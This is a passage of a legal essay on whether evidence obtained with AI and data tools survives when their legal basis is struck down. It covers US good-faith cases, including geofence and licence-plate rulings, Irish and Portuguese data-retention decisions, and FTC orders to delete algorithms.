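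Defendants can normally invoke the exclusionary rule only if the search violated their own rights, so a defendant flagged through other people's phone records may be unable to use it. The violation usually has to be constitutional, too. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for a driving offence that called only for a summons under state law, then found cocaine on him. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the cocaine because the arrest broke state law but not the Fourth Amendment. If an AI system is struck down only for breaching an ordinary statute, prosecutors may therefore still be able to use its outputs in a federal trial.

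State courts can be stricter. In September 2024 a county court in Oklahoma suppressed licence-plate scanner evidence because state law prohibited that use of the technology, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). A police sergeant had stopped a car for swerving and checked a federal plate database to see whether its occupants were telling the truth about their journey. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reports that they were. Police seized a handgun and nearly $100,000 in cash.

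### When evidence survives an unlawful search

Prosecutors can use evidence that was first found unlawfully if investigators also obtained it from an independent, lawful source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents entered a Boston warehouse unlawfully and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and returned to seize the bales. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway and nothing from the first entry had influenced the judge who issued it.

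Under the inevitable discovery exception, police need only show that they would eventually have found the evidence lawfully. The leading case, *Nix v. Williams* (1984), concerned a murder suspect who led police to a child's body after a detective had questioned him unlawfully. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, so the Court accepted that they would have found the body without the suspect's help.

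Courts can also admit evidence if its connection to the unlawful act is weak enough, which lawyers call attenuation. Judges consider how much time passed, whether something else intervened, and how serious the misconduct was. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective stopped a man without sufficient reason, discovered an old arrest warrant for a traffic offence, arrested him and found methamphetamine. The Court admitted the drugs because, although only minutes had passed, the warrant already existed and the detective had been careless at worst.

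### Good faith

The good-faith exception matters most when a court strikes down a legal basis years later, because it depends on what police could reasonably have believed when they acted, while the exceptions above depend on how they found the evidence. Irish courts have their own good-faith test. The American one developed through four Supreme Court cases.

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in California searched for drugs under a warrant that a judge should not have issued, because the supporting evidence was too weak. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use what the police found. It reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, and that there is nothing to deter when an officer reasonably trusts a judge. Courts still exclude the evidence if the officer misled the judge, if the judge approved the request without properly reviewing it, or if the warrant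 was so flawed that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) is the closest of the four to the invented agency's case. An Illinois statute let officials inspect scrapyards without a warrant, and a detective who used it found stolen cars in a Chicago yard. The next day a federal court held the statute unconstitutional. The Supreme Court voted five to four to extend the good-faith exception to officers who rely on a statute, unless they should have known it was unconstitutional. The agency's investigators also relied on a statute that appeared valid, so their evidence would probably be admissible under *Krull*.

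In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can use evidence from a search that a later ruling makes unlawful, if the police followed binding precedent at the time. Police in Alabama had searched a car in a way that the local federal appeals court had approved, and found a gun. While Willie Davis was appealing, the Supreme Court held in another case that such searches were unlawful. That ruling applied retroactively to Davis because his case was still open, but the Court still allowed the gun as evidence. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and officers who follow binding precedent have done nothing that should be deterred.

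In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant listed in a neighbouring county's police database, and found drugs and a pistol. A court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the entry. Five justices admitted the evidence because the mistake was isolated carelessness. They reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, for "recurring or systemic negligence". If a police force keeps using matching software that it knows often returns the wrong person, it will find *Herring* harder to rely on.

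Courts have applied the good-faith exception even where the officials involved had no power to act. In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that a large part of the state was still a Native American reservation, where Oklahoma could not prosecute Native Americans for major crimes. State judges had been issuing search warrants there for decades. The 10th Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for the region, records that one trial court applied the exception to warrants state judges had issued before *McGirt*. In another case, a trial court found both the warrant and the arrest unlawful but still admitted the evidence, according to Law Week Colorado's *Court opinions 10th Circuit Court of Appeals opinion for Dec 15*.

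A defendant whose conviction is final has even less chance of successfully challenging the evidence. Since 1976, federal courts reviewing state convictions have generally refused to hear claims about unlawfully obtained evidence if the state courts gave the defendant a fair opportunity to raise them.

### Chatrie v. United States

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage appeared to show him talking on a phone beforehand, but more than three weeks later the police still had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a particular time.

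The warrant concerned Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google searched a database without using machine learning, but like many AI tools, the search started with everyone's data and ended with a suspect. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 accounts whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Officers chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including those outside the 150-metre radius. Officers then chose three, and Google supplied the names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. The warrant gave officers very little guidance on how to choose accounts at either stage.

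The trial judge held in 2022 that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the data because the officers had reasonably relied on it. Chatrie pleaded guilty but reserved his right to appeal on this point, and received 141 months in prison, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). Without that reservation, his plea would normally have prevented the appeal. An appeals panel then held that there had been no search, and the full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on that question, which left the result unchanged.

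In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan relied on *Carpenter*, a 2018 ruling that protected a week of location records from mobile phone masts. Google's location records were more precise, and they also let police trace anyone's past movements, even if they had not suspected that person at the time. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period, and that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also wrote that Chatrie had not given up his privacy by turning on an ordinary phone feature. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the data as Chatrie's property.

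The Court did not decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the second and third stages were unlawful because the warrant left too much to the police. The Court also left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the good-faith exception applies. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that "not one iota of the majority opinion" would affect the outcome. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because the exception will "almost certainly" apply. That seems right, because the officers had a warrant for a fairly new technique and most of the seven appeals judges who thought there had been a search also accepted the exception.

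However, in February 2025 a federal court in Oklahoma suppressed evidence from another geofence warrant. It refused to apply the good-faith exception because the warrant seemed to be the result of a "slipshod effort", according to *E.D.Okla.: Geofence warrant held 4A violation with no GFE*. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find Chatrie's warrant too broad. The court had set the case for argument by 20 October, according to Mealey's' *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), but does not appear to have ruled yet.

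If the invented agency were American, *Chatrie* would help its claimants with only part of their phone records. Records of where someone was when she made a call now have strong protection, but the numbers she dialled may not, because the Court distinguished, rather than overruled, a 1979 case that left them unprotected.

### Two rulings on licence plates

Flock Safety cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the number plates and stores the sightings in a database that police can search. One evening in May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, began following a Mazda. Judge Sara Hill later found that the only apparent reason was its Californian number plate. *Judge Calls Flock Search ‘Indiscriminate Mass Surveillance,’ Throws Out Evidence* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Alaniz ran the plate through Flock and a similar system and got more than 50 sightings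 from the previous month, which showed a short trip to the California border. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search, although he had not yet seen a violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026).

Alaniz then saw the driver, Melisa Kyle, change lanes without signalling and follow another vehicle too closely. He pulled her over and, citing the short trip, asked to search the car. She refused, so he held her there for a drug dog to sniff the car. Officers found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

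On 1 October Hill suppressed all the evidence that followed the plate search. She held that the query itself was a search, for which Alaniz had neither a warrant nor probable cause (roughly, good reason to expect evidence of a crime). Most courts had allowed such queries because of *Knotts*, a 1983 case in which police used a beeper to follow a car on public roads. Hill thought a system that records every passing car and lets police search those records whenever they like was closer to *Chatrie*. The traffic violations gave Alaniz an independent reason to stop Kyle, but his decision to search her car rested mainly on the travel log (Smalley 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*).

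The good-faith exception did not keep Hill from suppressing the drugs, though neither Smalley nor Torpey reports whether the government relied on it. A good-faith argument would be weaker here than in Chatrie's case. Alaniz had no warrant, so prosecutors could not rely on *Leon*. They could cite *Davis* and point out that Alaniz searched a month before *Chatrie*, when *Knotts* seemed to permit it. However, *Davis* concerned binding precedent that specifically allowed the search. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Tenth Circuit had decided whether police need a warrant for plate histories, and other trial judges' rulings are not binding. If the government appeals, the case could test how far good faith protects police who use a new tool before the law is clear.

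Three other federal judges in Oklahoma, including one in Hill's district, have recently allowed such searches. For now, whether a driver's travel log is admissible in Tulsa could depend on which judge hears the case.

The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, in which two non-profit groups had used the state constitution to challenge warrantless searches of plate data from the city's nearly 500 cameras. Reason calls this result much more typical than Hill's. The groups plan to appeal. Nishar and Crocker (2026), colleagues of the groups' lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the judge ignored Supreme Court rulings on how revealing a collection of location data can be. In a similar case from Norfolk, Virginia, which is under appeal, the judge thought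 that cameras at fixed points on public roads did not capture anyone's full movements.

The San Jose groups wanted to stop the searches, not exclude evidence from a trial. In a suit like this, good faith would not prevent a court from ordering the city to change its practice, and a win for the groups would not set any drug dealer free. But they must first persuade the court that the searches are unlawful, and Kyle's case does not require a California court to agree with Hill.

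### When an AI match is only a lead

Police often treat an AI match as a tip and build the case on other evidence. Suppose a camera films a shop robbery, and face-recognition software compares the robber with a state's driving-licence photos and returns the photo of a man named Cole. A detective shows the shopkeeper six photos, and the shopkeeper picks Cole's. Police then search his flat and find a stolen watch. A court later holds that police had no right to search the licence photos. At trial, prosecutors don't mention the match and rely on the shopkeeper and the watch.

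Cole first has to show that the match violated his constitutional rights. That may be difficult, because the Supreme Court said in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world. Cole would argue that comparing a face with millions of stored photos is very different from recognising someone in the street, much as Hill distinguished Flock from a beeper. If the police broke only a state statute, he would probably need to rely on state law.

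If he gets past this, the timing matters a lot. If an informant had named Cole before the software did, and the detective was already preparing the photos, the identification has an independent source. If a laboratory was already testing a fingerprint from the till, and Cole's prints were on file, prosecutors can argue that the police would inevitably have found him. Prosecutors need to show what the police were actually doing, because a detective can nearly always think of another way the case might have been solved.

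The shopkeeper's evidence needs separate treatment. In *United States v. Crews* (1980), police had unlawfully arrested a robbery suspect and taken the photo from which the victim identified him. The trial court excluded her identifications from the photo and a line-up, but the Supreme Court let her identify him in court because she remembered him from the robbery itself. Prosecutors would argue that the shopkeeper, too, remembers the suspect from the crime itself. A detailed description given before the match would support that argument, but a vague one would suggest that the shopkeeper's memory comes more from the photos.

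Face recognition software searches for the person who looks most like the culprit, so when it is wrong, it tends to return an innocent lookalike. A witness may then honestly identify that person as the culprit. The identification is weaker confirmation of the match than it appears, because both may rest on the same resemblance. Torpey describes how police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after a 93% match, although he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. A defendant can challenge an unreliable identification whether or not the search was lawful.

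To decide whether the watch is admissible, the judge would remove the match from the warrant application and ask whether the rest still gave probable cause. The Tenth Circuit did this in 2025 after officers had unlawfully looked into a storage unit before seeking a warrant. Without what they had seen there, the application did not show probable cause. Church reports in *United States v. Blasdel* that evidence from a later search of the defendant's house was also inadmissible, and that the court vacated a conviction and a 188-month sentence. The shopkeeper's identification could support Cole's warrant by itself if it is independent, but if it is also tainted, the warrant may have little left to support it.

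### Matches that nobody discloses

Cole can't raise any of this if he doesn't know about the match. A police report may say only that detectives "developed a suspect", which makes the case seem to begin with the shopkeeper. Even if he learns that police used face recognition, he may not know when they ran the search, what other names it returned or whether they already suspected him. Without those facts, he can't show that the match led to the rest of the evidence, and the judge can't check a claim that police had an independent source.

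Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, but they may not think this includes a lead they don't plan to mention at trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, witnesses had picked a man's photo after software suggested him as a possible match. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software and how police had used it. The defence can use this information to test the match's reliability, and it could also help to show what part the match played in the investigation.

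Kyle was in a much better position, because the judge knew when Alaniz had made his query and what he had typed. A force that wants to be able to use its evidence after a later ruling should keep similar records for every match, along with the names of any suspects it already had. These records could save the case if they show that an informant came before the match, and if the match came first, prosecutors will at least learn this before the trial.

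### Whether good faith should cover a whole programme

Supporters of the good-faith exception can argue that an officer who uses a system approved by judges or legislators can't be expected to predict a ruling several years away. Excluding the evidence would not change what the officer did, and could free people who are plainly guilty. Many cases could be affected, since Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. Police can still be expected to obey the ruling from the day a court issues it, so the public benefits from the new rule without losing thousands of old cases.

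This argument is persuasive for the officer, but senior officials usually decide whether to set up a surveillance programme, and they have lawyers to advise them and time to ask a court or legislature for clear authority. If every search before the first adverse ruling produces usable evidence, they have good reason to start before settling the legal question. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor made a similar objection in her dissent in *Krull*, arguing that legislators would be tempted to pass unconstitutional search laws if police could use the results until a court intervened. Cushing (2026), in *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case*, complains that the first people to suffer a new kind of violation set the precedent, while the government is excused because no precedent existed.

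The history of geofence warrants supports the objection. Google received its first in 2016, and the Supreme Court did not decide that they involved a search until 2026. By then Google had moved the data onto users' phones and had been unable to answer such warrants for almost a year. Courts can also admit evidence on grounds of good faith without deciding whether the search was lawful, which lets a programme continue while its legality is unresolved. *Leon* permits judges to decide the legal question first, and they should usually do so when it affects thousands of other searches.

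Courts would do better to judge the programme and the officer separately. This approach is compatible with *Herring*, where the Court distinguished systemic negligence from an isolated mistake, and with *Strieff*, where it noted that the unlawful stop did not appear to be part of a wider pattern. A judge could ask who approved the system, what legal advice they had, and whether they tried to get a ruling before using it widely. Police who obtained a warrant for each search would usually be able to keep their evidence. A department that gave its officers access to millions of travel records without a warrant or statutory authority would have a much weaker claim to good faith, even if each officer followed its instructions.

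## Evidence in Europe after data-retention laws were struck down

European courts have also let prosecutors use evidence that police obtained under a law later found invalid. The main example is phone records, the kind of data that the invented agency fed into its model. Phone companies across the EU had to keep these records under laws that courts later struck down. None of the cases below involved machine learning, but they show what happens to convictions when the law behind the data turns out to be invalid.

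### How the retention laws fell

A 2006 EU directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep traffic and location data for six months to two years. The companies did not record what people said. Each state implemented the directive through its own law. Ireland chose two years, and Portugal chose one.

In April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice declared the data-retention directive invalid. The directive covered everyone who used a phone, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no objective limits on which officials could see the data. The law firm Matheson quotes the court as saying that the directive interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population".

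That ruling left the national laws in place. In December 2016, in *Tele2*, the court held that EU law also prohibits national laws that require companies to keep everyone's data to fight crime. A state may still require companies to keep data on particular groups or areas, if a court or independent body reviews requests for access. In 2020 the court allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it let a French authority use retained IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to pursue copyright infringement.

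### Two rules about the consequences

On 5 April 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Ireland's data-retention law, in a challenge by Graham Dwyer, a convicted murderer. It held that national courts may not limit the invalidity of such a law to future cases, so Ireland could not treat its law as valid for the years before the ruling.

The court also held that national law determines whether prosecutors can use the data at trial. An Irish judge must therefore accept that the police obtained the data unlawfully, but may still admit it. EU law limits this freedom in two ways.

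Under the first principle, equivalence, a country must protect EU rights at least as well as it protects similar rights under its own law. If Irish courts apply a strict test to evidence from an unconstitutional house search, they can't apply a weaker one to phone data that police obtained in breach of EU law.

The second is effectiveness, which means that national rules must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult for people to use their EU rights. This does not require courts to exclude all unlawfully obtained evidence, but the EU Court of Justice said in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), and again in *Prokuratuur* (2021), that they must disregard it if defendants cannot comment effectively on it, it comes from a technical field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

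Suppose prosecutors produce a map of a defendant's movements but withhold the phone-mast records behind it. A phone usually connects to the nearest mast, but a metal lorry can block the signal and make it connect to one further away. Without the records, the defendant may have no way to show that this happened.

### Dwyer's case and the JC test

Elaine O'Hara disappeared near Dublin in August 2012, and a dog walker found her remains in September 2013. Around the same time, two phones turned up in a reservoir. Police recovered more than 2,600 text messages from these phones, another of O'Hara's phones and her laptop. Prosecutors argued that the messages showed Graham Dwyer planning to kill her. He denied that the unregistered phones were his, so in October 2013 the gardaí (the Irish police) obtained location records for his work phone, which he accepted he used. The records helped link him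 to the unregistered phones. A jury convicted him in March 2015, according to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Graham Dwyer* (2024).

Dwyer then brought the separate civil case that he won in Luxembourg. The ruling established that the retention law was invalid, but he still had to persuade the Irish criminal courts to exclude the records.

Irish courts apply a test from *JC*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about police who had entered a home under a search-warrant law that the court later struck down. Until then, Irish courts had generally excluded unconstitutionally obtained evidence even if the police had acted innocently. Under *JC*, they still exclude it if the breach was "deliberate and conscious", unless there are exceptional circumstances. They treat recklessness and gross negligence the same way. Otherwise, the prosecution can use the evidence if it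 shows that the breach was inadvertent or resulted from a later development in the law. Even then, courts exclude evidence that nobody could have obtained lawfully.

*JC* resembles the American good-faith exception, but it more clearly directs judges to look beyond the officer who collected the evidence. Hamilton (2024), in *Bad news for privacy rights*, notes that judges must also consider the senior officials who made the important decisions.

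### The majority in Smyth

The Supreme Court first applied *JC* to retained phone data in the case of Caolan Smyth. In May 2017 a driver shot James Gately at a petrol station in Dublin. In June and November that year, police obtained phone data that matched the movements of the gunman's car. A court convicted Smyth of attempted murder in January 2021 and sentenced him to 20 years. The Irish Times' *DPP accepts phone data used to convict men was obtained unlawfully* (2023) reports that the prosecution later accepted that police had obtained the data unlawfully.

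In June 2024 the Supreme Court upheld Smyth's conviction by six votes to one. Justice Maurice Collins, writing for the majority, accepted several of Smyth's arguments. He held that the EU principle of equivalence required courts to apply the same test to a breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as to a breach of the Irish constitution. He also held that Smyth could object to the data without admitting that the phone was his, because he had a right not to incriminate himself. In the United States, by contrast, defendants normally have to show that a search violated their own rights.

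But Collins held that the breach was neither deliberate nor conscious. The 2011 retention Act was in force when gardaí used it, and it was not so obviously invalid that they should have refused to rely on it. He attributed the illegality to a later legal development, Dwyer's victory.

Smyth also lost on the backstop. Collins did not require prosecutors to invent a lawful retention scheme for 2017 and prove that it would have produced the same data, because that would involve too much guesswork. He thought the backstop was for cases such as torture or breaches of lawyer-client confidentiality. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that he also gave weight to the seriousness of the crime, the limited and targeted access to the data, and the data's undisputed reliability. He concluded that excluding the data would bring the administration of justice into disrepute.

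The Supreme Court did overturn the conviction of Smyth's co-defendant, Gary McAreavey, but for a reason unrelated to the phone data. The trial court had inferred from McAreavey's part in burning the car that he believed Smyth had committed some serious offence, and the Supreme Court thought this was not enough to convict him.

### Hogan's dissent

In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smyth* (2024), Justice Gerard Hogan would have excluded the data and quashed Smyth's conviction as well. He noted that nobody really disputed that the conviction would fail without the data.

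Hogan disagreed with the majority mainly about what the state should have known by June 2017. *Digital Rights Ireland* had struck down the directive behind the Irish Act three years earlier, when, as he put it, the "lights were already flashing red". *Tele2* had ruled general retention under national laws unlawful six months before the gardaí asked for the data. In April 2017, John Murray, a former chief justice, completed a report for the government that found the Irish system breached EU law. Hogan called the system's continued use "reckless and grossly negligent", according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court finds phone data was admissible* (2024).

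The majority is more persuasive about the gardaí than about the government. No court had ruled on the Irish Act when officers relied on it, but ministers had the judgments and Murray's report. The UK passed a replacement law within about three months of *Digital Rights Ireland*. Ireland published an outline of its replacement in 2017 but had not introduced it in parliament when Dwyer won in 2022.

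*Tele2* had made the rule against general retention clear before Gately was shot, so it also seems wrong to describe the illegality as a later development. The later ruling only formally applied that rule to an Irish Act that plainly required general retention.

Hamilton argues that the decision makes recklessness by the state far too hard to prove. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had raised a similar concern in its *Submissions of Amicus Curiae* to the Supreme Court, arguing that accepting the lower courts' reasoning would effectively abandon the *JC* test, which is meant partly to deter future breaches.

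### Dwyer's final loss

The Supreme Court dismissed Dwyer's appeal on 31 July 2024, six weeks after its ruling in *Smyth*. It accepted that gardaí had obtained his location records in breach of the Charter but held, under *JC*, that the trial judge had properly admitted them. His case for exclusion was weaker than Smyth's because gardaí had requested his records in 2013, six months before *Digital Rights Ireland*, when they had much better grounds for thinking the Act was valid.

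Dwyer would have lost even if the court had excluded the records. An Irish appeal court can uphold a conviction despite an error at the trial if no miscarriage of justice has occurred. Irish Legal News reports that Collins thought the other evidence linking Dwyer to the phones was "overwhelming and unanswerable". Some of the text messages closely matched events in Dwyer's work and private life. Hogan agreed to dismiss the appeal because he now considered himself bound by *Smyth*.

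Both appellants in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Tynan & Fitzgerald*, which the Irish Court of Appeal decided in April 2025, dropped their objections to phone evidence because of these rulings.

This does not mean Irish police can keep using general retention indefinitely. Peter Charleton, one of the judges in the *Smyth* majority, and the researcher Victoria O'Connor see future cases as the real problem. After 2022, officials who use the old system can hardly say they did not know it was unlawful. Ireland amended its law that year to provide for 12 months' retention on national security grounds.

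Charleton and O'Connor argue in *EU Data Nullification* that the Luxembourg court was wrong to forbid general retention. They point to the gang that murdered the journalist Veronica Guerin in 1996. Three of its seven main participants had no convictions, and police did not suspect the other four at the time, so an order to keep data only on likely criminals would have missed them. Phone records later helped to show how the gang's members had communicated. This is a serious objection to targeted retention. Their comparison between phone records and what a passing witness might see is much weaker, because general retention covers everyone in the country for two years. Their case for general retention may still influence legislation, since the European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on new EU-wide retention rules.

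### Portugal's ruling and final convictions

Portuguese institutions disagreed about the country's retention law well before it was struck down. In July 2017 the data protection authority decided to stop applying the law in its own cases because it conflicted with EU law. The same month, the Constitutional Court took a more favourable view, partly because the Portuguese law had safeguards that the directive lacked, such as limits on access. In 2019 the ombudsman asked the court to review the law again.

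In April 2022, two weeks after Dwyer's win in Luxembourg, the Tribunal Constitucional's *Acórdão n.º 268/2022* (2022) struck down the main provisions of Portugal's data-retention law. The court objected that the law required everyone's traffic and location data to be kept for a year, but did not require it to be stored inside the EU. It also struck down the rule on giving the data to investigators, because nobody had to tell people afterwards that investigators had seen their records.

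Under article 282 of Portugal's constitution, a ruling of this kind normally takes effect from the day the unconstitutional law came into force, here in 2008. The court did not restrict this retroactive effect. Portugal's prosecutor general, Lucília Gago, asked the court to annul the ruling, but it refused in May 2022 because she had no standing.

Article 282 of Portugal's Constitution protects final court decisions when a law is struck down. The Constitutional Court can lift this protection if the law concerns criminal matters and is less favourable to the defendant, but it did not do so in its ruling on phone data. On 6 September 2022, Portugal's Supreme Court relied on this clause when it refused to reopen two convictions.

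The first man was serving six years for drug trafficking, and his conviction had become final in March 2021. He argued that police could tap his phone only because phone companies had stored its number and device code. The court replied that these were ordinary identifying details, not records of past calls, and that a judge had authorised the taps under a different law. It also held that only an express decision by the Constitutional Court could open final convictions to review. The Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Processo nº 4243/17.0T9PRT-K.S1* (2022) acknowledges that the constitutional scholar Jorge Miranda disagrees. He thinks the Constitutional Court must lift the protection of final convictions in such cases, and that if it doesn't, the criminal courts should review the convictions themselves.

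The Supreme Court answered that the clause on favourable laws mainly covers rules that define crimes and punishments, whereas these provisions concerned data storage and notice to the people affected. But when a conviction rests on retained location data alone, storage rules can determine whether the person goes to prison as much as the definition of the offence can.

The second man had received a suspended two-year sentence for working illegally in private security. His conviction became final on 28 April 2022, a few days after the Constitutional Court's decision and about five weeks before the official gazette published it. The timing made little difference because retained data had not led to his conviction. The police evidence came from live phone taps, and his offence was not on the list of serious crimes for which investigators could request retained data, according to the Supremo Tribunal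 de Justiça's *Processo nº 618/16.0SMPRT-B.S1* (2022).

So neither case tested the clause against a conviction that rested on the unlawful data. But the court stated its rule in general terms and took the same approach in another case that November. Fidalgo (2023), in *Conservação de Metadados*, thinks the court was right. She adds that even if the Constitutional Court had lifted the protection, the Supreme Court would still have had to check whether the invalid law was a basis for each conviction.

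### Pending, on appeal and final

The table compares how the two countries treat a defendant at each stage of a case.

| Stage of the case | Ireland | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Trial pending | Data admissible if it passes the *JC* test | Invalidity applies from 2008, so the defendant can object to the data |
| Conviction on appeal | Same test; Smyth and Dwyer both lost | Same position as a pending trial |
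| Conviction final | Usually stands | Stands unless the Constitutional Court expressly decides otherwise |

In Ireland, the stage of a case has so far made little difference to the result. Reynolds reports in *Graham Dwyer ruling fails to prevent use of mobile phone data* that Justice Tony Hunt admitted phone data in a Dublin murder case, in the first Irish trial ruling after the EU Court of Justice's decision. People with final convictions face a further obstacle. In *A v Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006), the Irish Supreme Court refused to free a man who had pleaded guilty under a sexual-offence law that it had just struck down.

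Portugal distinguishes much more sharply between open and final cases. In an open case, the defendant can invoke a rule that voids evidence from unlawful intrusion into private communications. But prosecutors may be able to use billing data instead. Phone companies can keep some data for six months to settle disputes over bills, and Fidalgo argues that a judge can order them to hand it over under an older provision, which came back into force when the court struck down its replacement. If she is right, striking down a modern statute may return the police to an earlier, narrower power. In old cases, this helps only if someone copied the billing data before the company deleted it.

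### What this implies for an AI tool

The courts in these cases did not consider AI, so the rest of this section is inference. Suppose police use a program to search a year of location records for everyone in a region, looking for phones that travelled together before a robbery. Prosecutors relied on a similar pattern after the 1998 Omagh bombing, when the movements of two phones suggested that a scout car had driven ahead of the car carrying the bomb. The program finds two such phones, and police arrest their owners. Two years later, a court strikes down the law under which the phone companies kept the records.

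In Ireland, the *JC* test would probably focus on what officials knew when they ran the program. If they had relied on a statute that nobody had seriously questioned, prosecutors could cite *Dwyer*. If a court had already condemned a nearly identical law elsewhere in the EU, prosecutors would need *Smyth*, and their case would be weaker than the prosecution's there. Collins relied on the limited and targeted access to the data, while this program searched everyone's data. He also relied on the fact that nobody disputed the data's reliability. The owners of the two phones may well dispute the program's reliability, since people who commute on the same train also travel together.

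The duty to disregard evidence could matter even more. A location record is fairly easy to check, because an expert can compare it with the position of the mast. A score from a machine-learning model is harder to challenge if the defence does not know how the model works or how often it picks out innocent commuters. If the score is also the main evidence, it could meet all the conditions in *La Quadrature du Net*, and an Irish or Portuguese court would then have to disregard it even if national law would otherwise admit it.

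Prosecutors could reduce this risk by giving the defence the input records, the program's error rates and a chance to rerun the program. They can do so only if someone sealed the data and the exact version of the program, instead of deleting them, when the retention law was struck down.

Running the program again could also show whether the match has an independent source. If the police have a lawful copy of the billing records, they can run the program on those alone. If it still picks out the same two phones, prosecutors have a good argument that the unlawful records made no difference. The argument would be weaker if the model had learned from the unlawful records what suspicious travel looks like. The European cases also leave open whether a defendant can object to what a model learned from other people's records.

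The invented agency would find it harder than the Irish police did to get unlawfully retained phone records admitted. The majority in *Smyth* weighed the intrusion against an attempted murder, and EU law generally reserves access to detailed location data for serious crime. Hiding a partner to keep a benefit is much less serious, so a court would have less reason to admit the records.

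## Orders to delete data and models

Even if a court keeps the phone records out of a fraud trial, the invented agency still has a model trained on them. To stop the agency from benefiting, a regulator or judge may have to order it to delete the model as well. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against businesses, began issuing such orders in 2019. American lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of the wrong.

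### The first orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on Facebook users and their friends through an app called GSRApp. Users were told that the app would not collect anything that identified them, but it collected their Facebook IDs. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the agency's complaint, so nobody opposed the FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019. The order required the company to delete the data and everything derived from it, and to name everyone it had shared either with.

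Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and broke its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, required the company to destroy those models.

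WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight-management app to children as young as eight. They collected health information without proper parental consent, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this was the first case under the American children's privacy law in which a company had to delete its models.

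The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was about how the company used face recognition. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran the system in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company agreed to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

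The wording changed little between these orders. The table's wording for WW comes from *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), its wording for Rite Aid from the FTC's own summary, and the 45-day deadline from HIPAA Journal.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | The app's data and any work product derived even partly from it, "including any algorithms or equations" | 10 days after the order took effect |
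| Everalbum (2021) | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users | 90 days; 30 for photos from closed accounts |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" children's data from the Kurbo programme | 90 days; 30 for the data |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images, and "any algorithms or other products that were developed using" them | 45 days for photos and videos |

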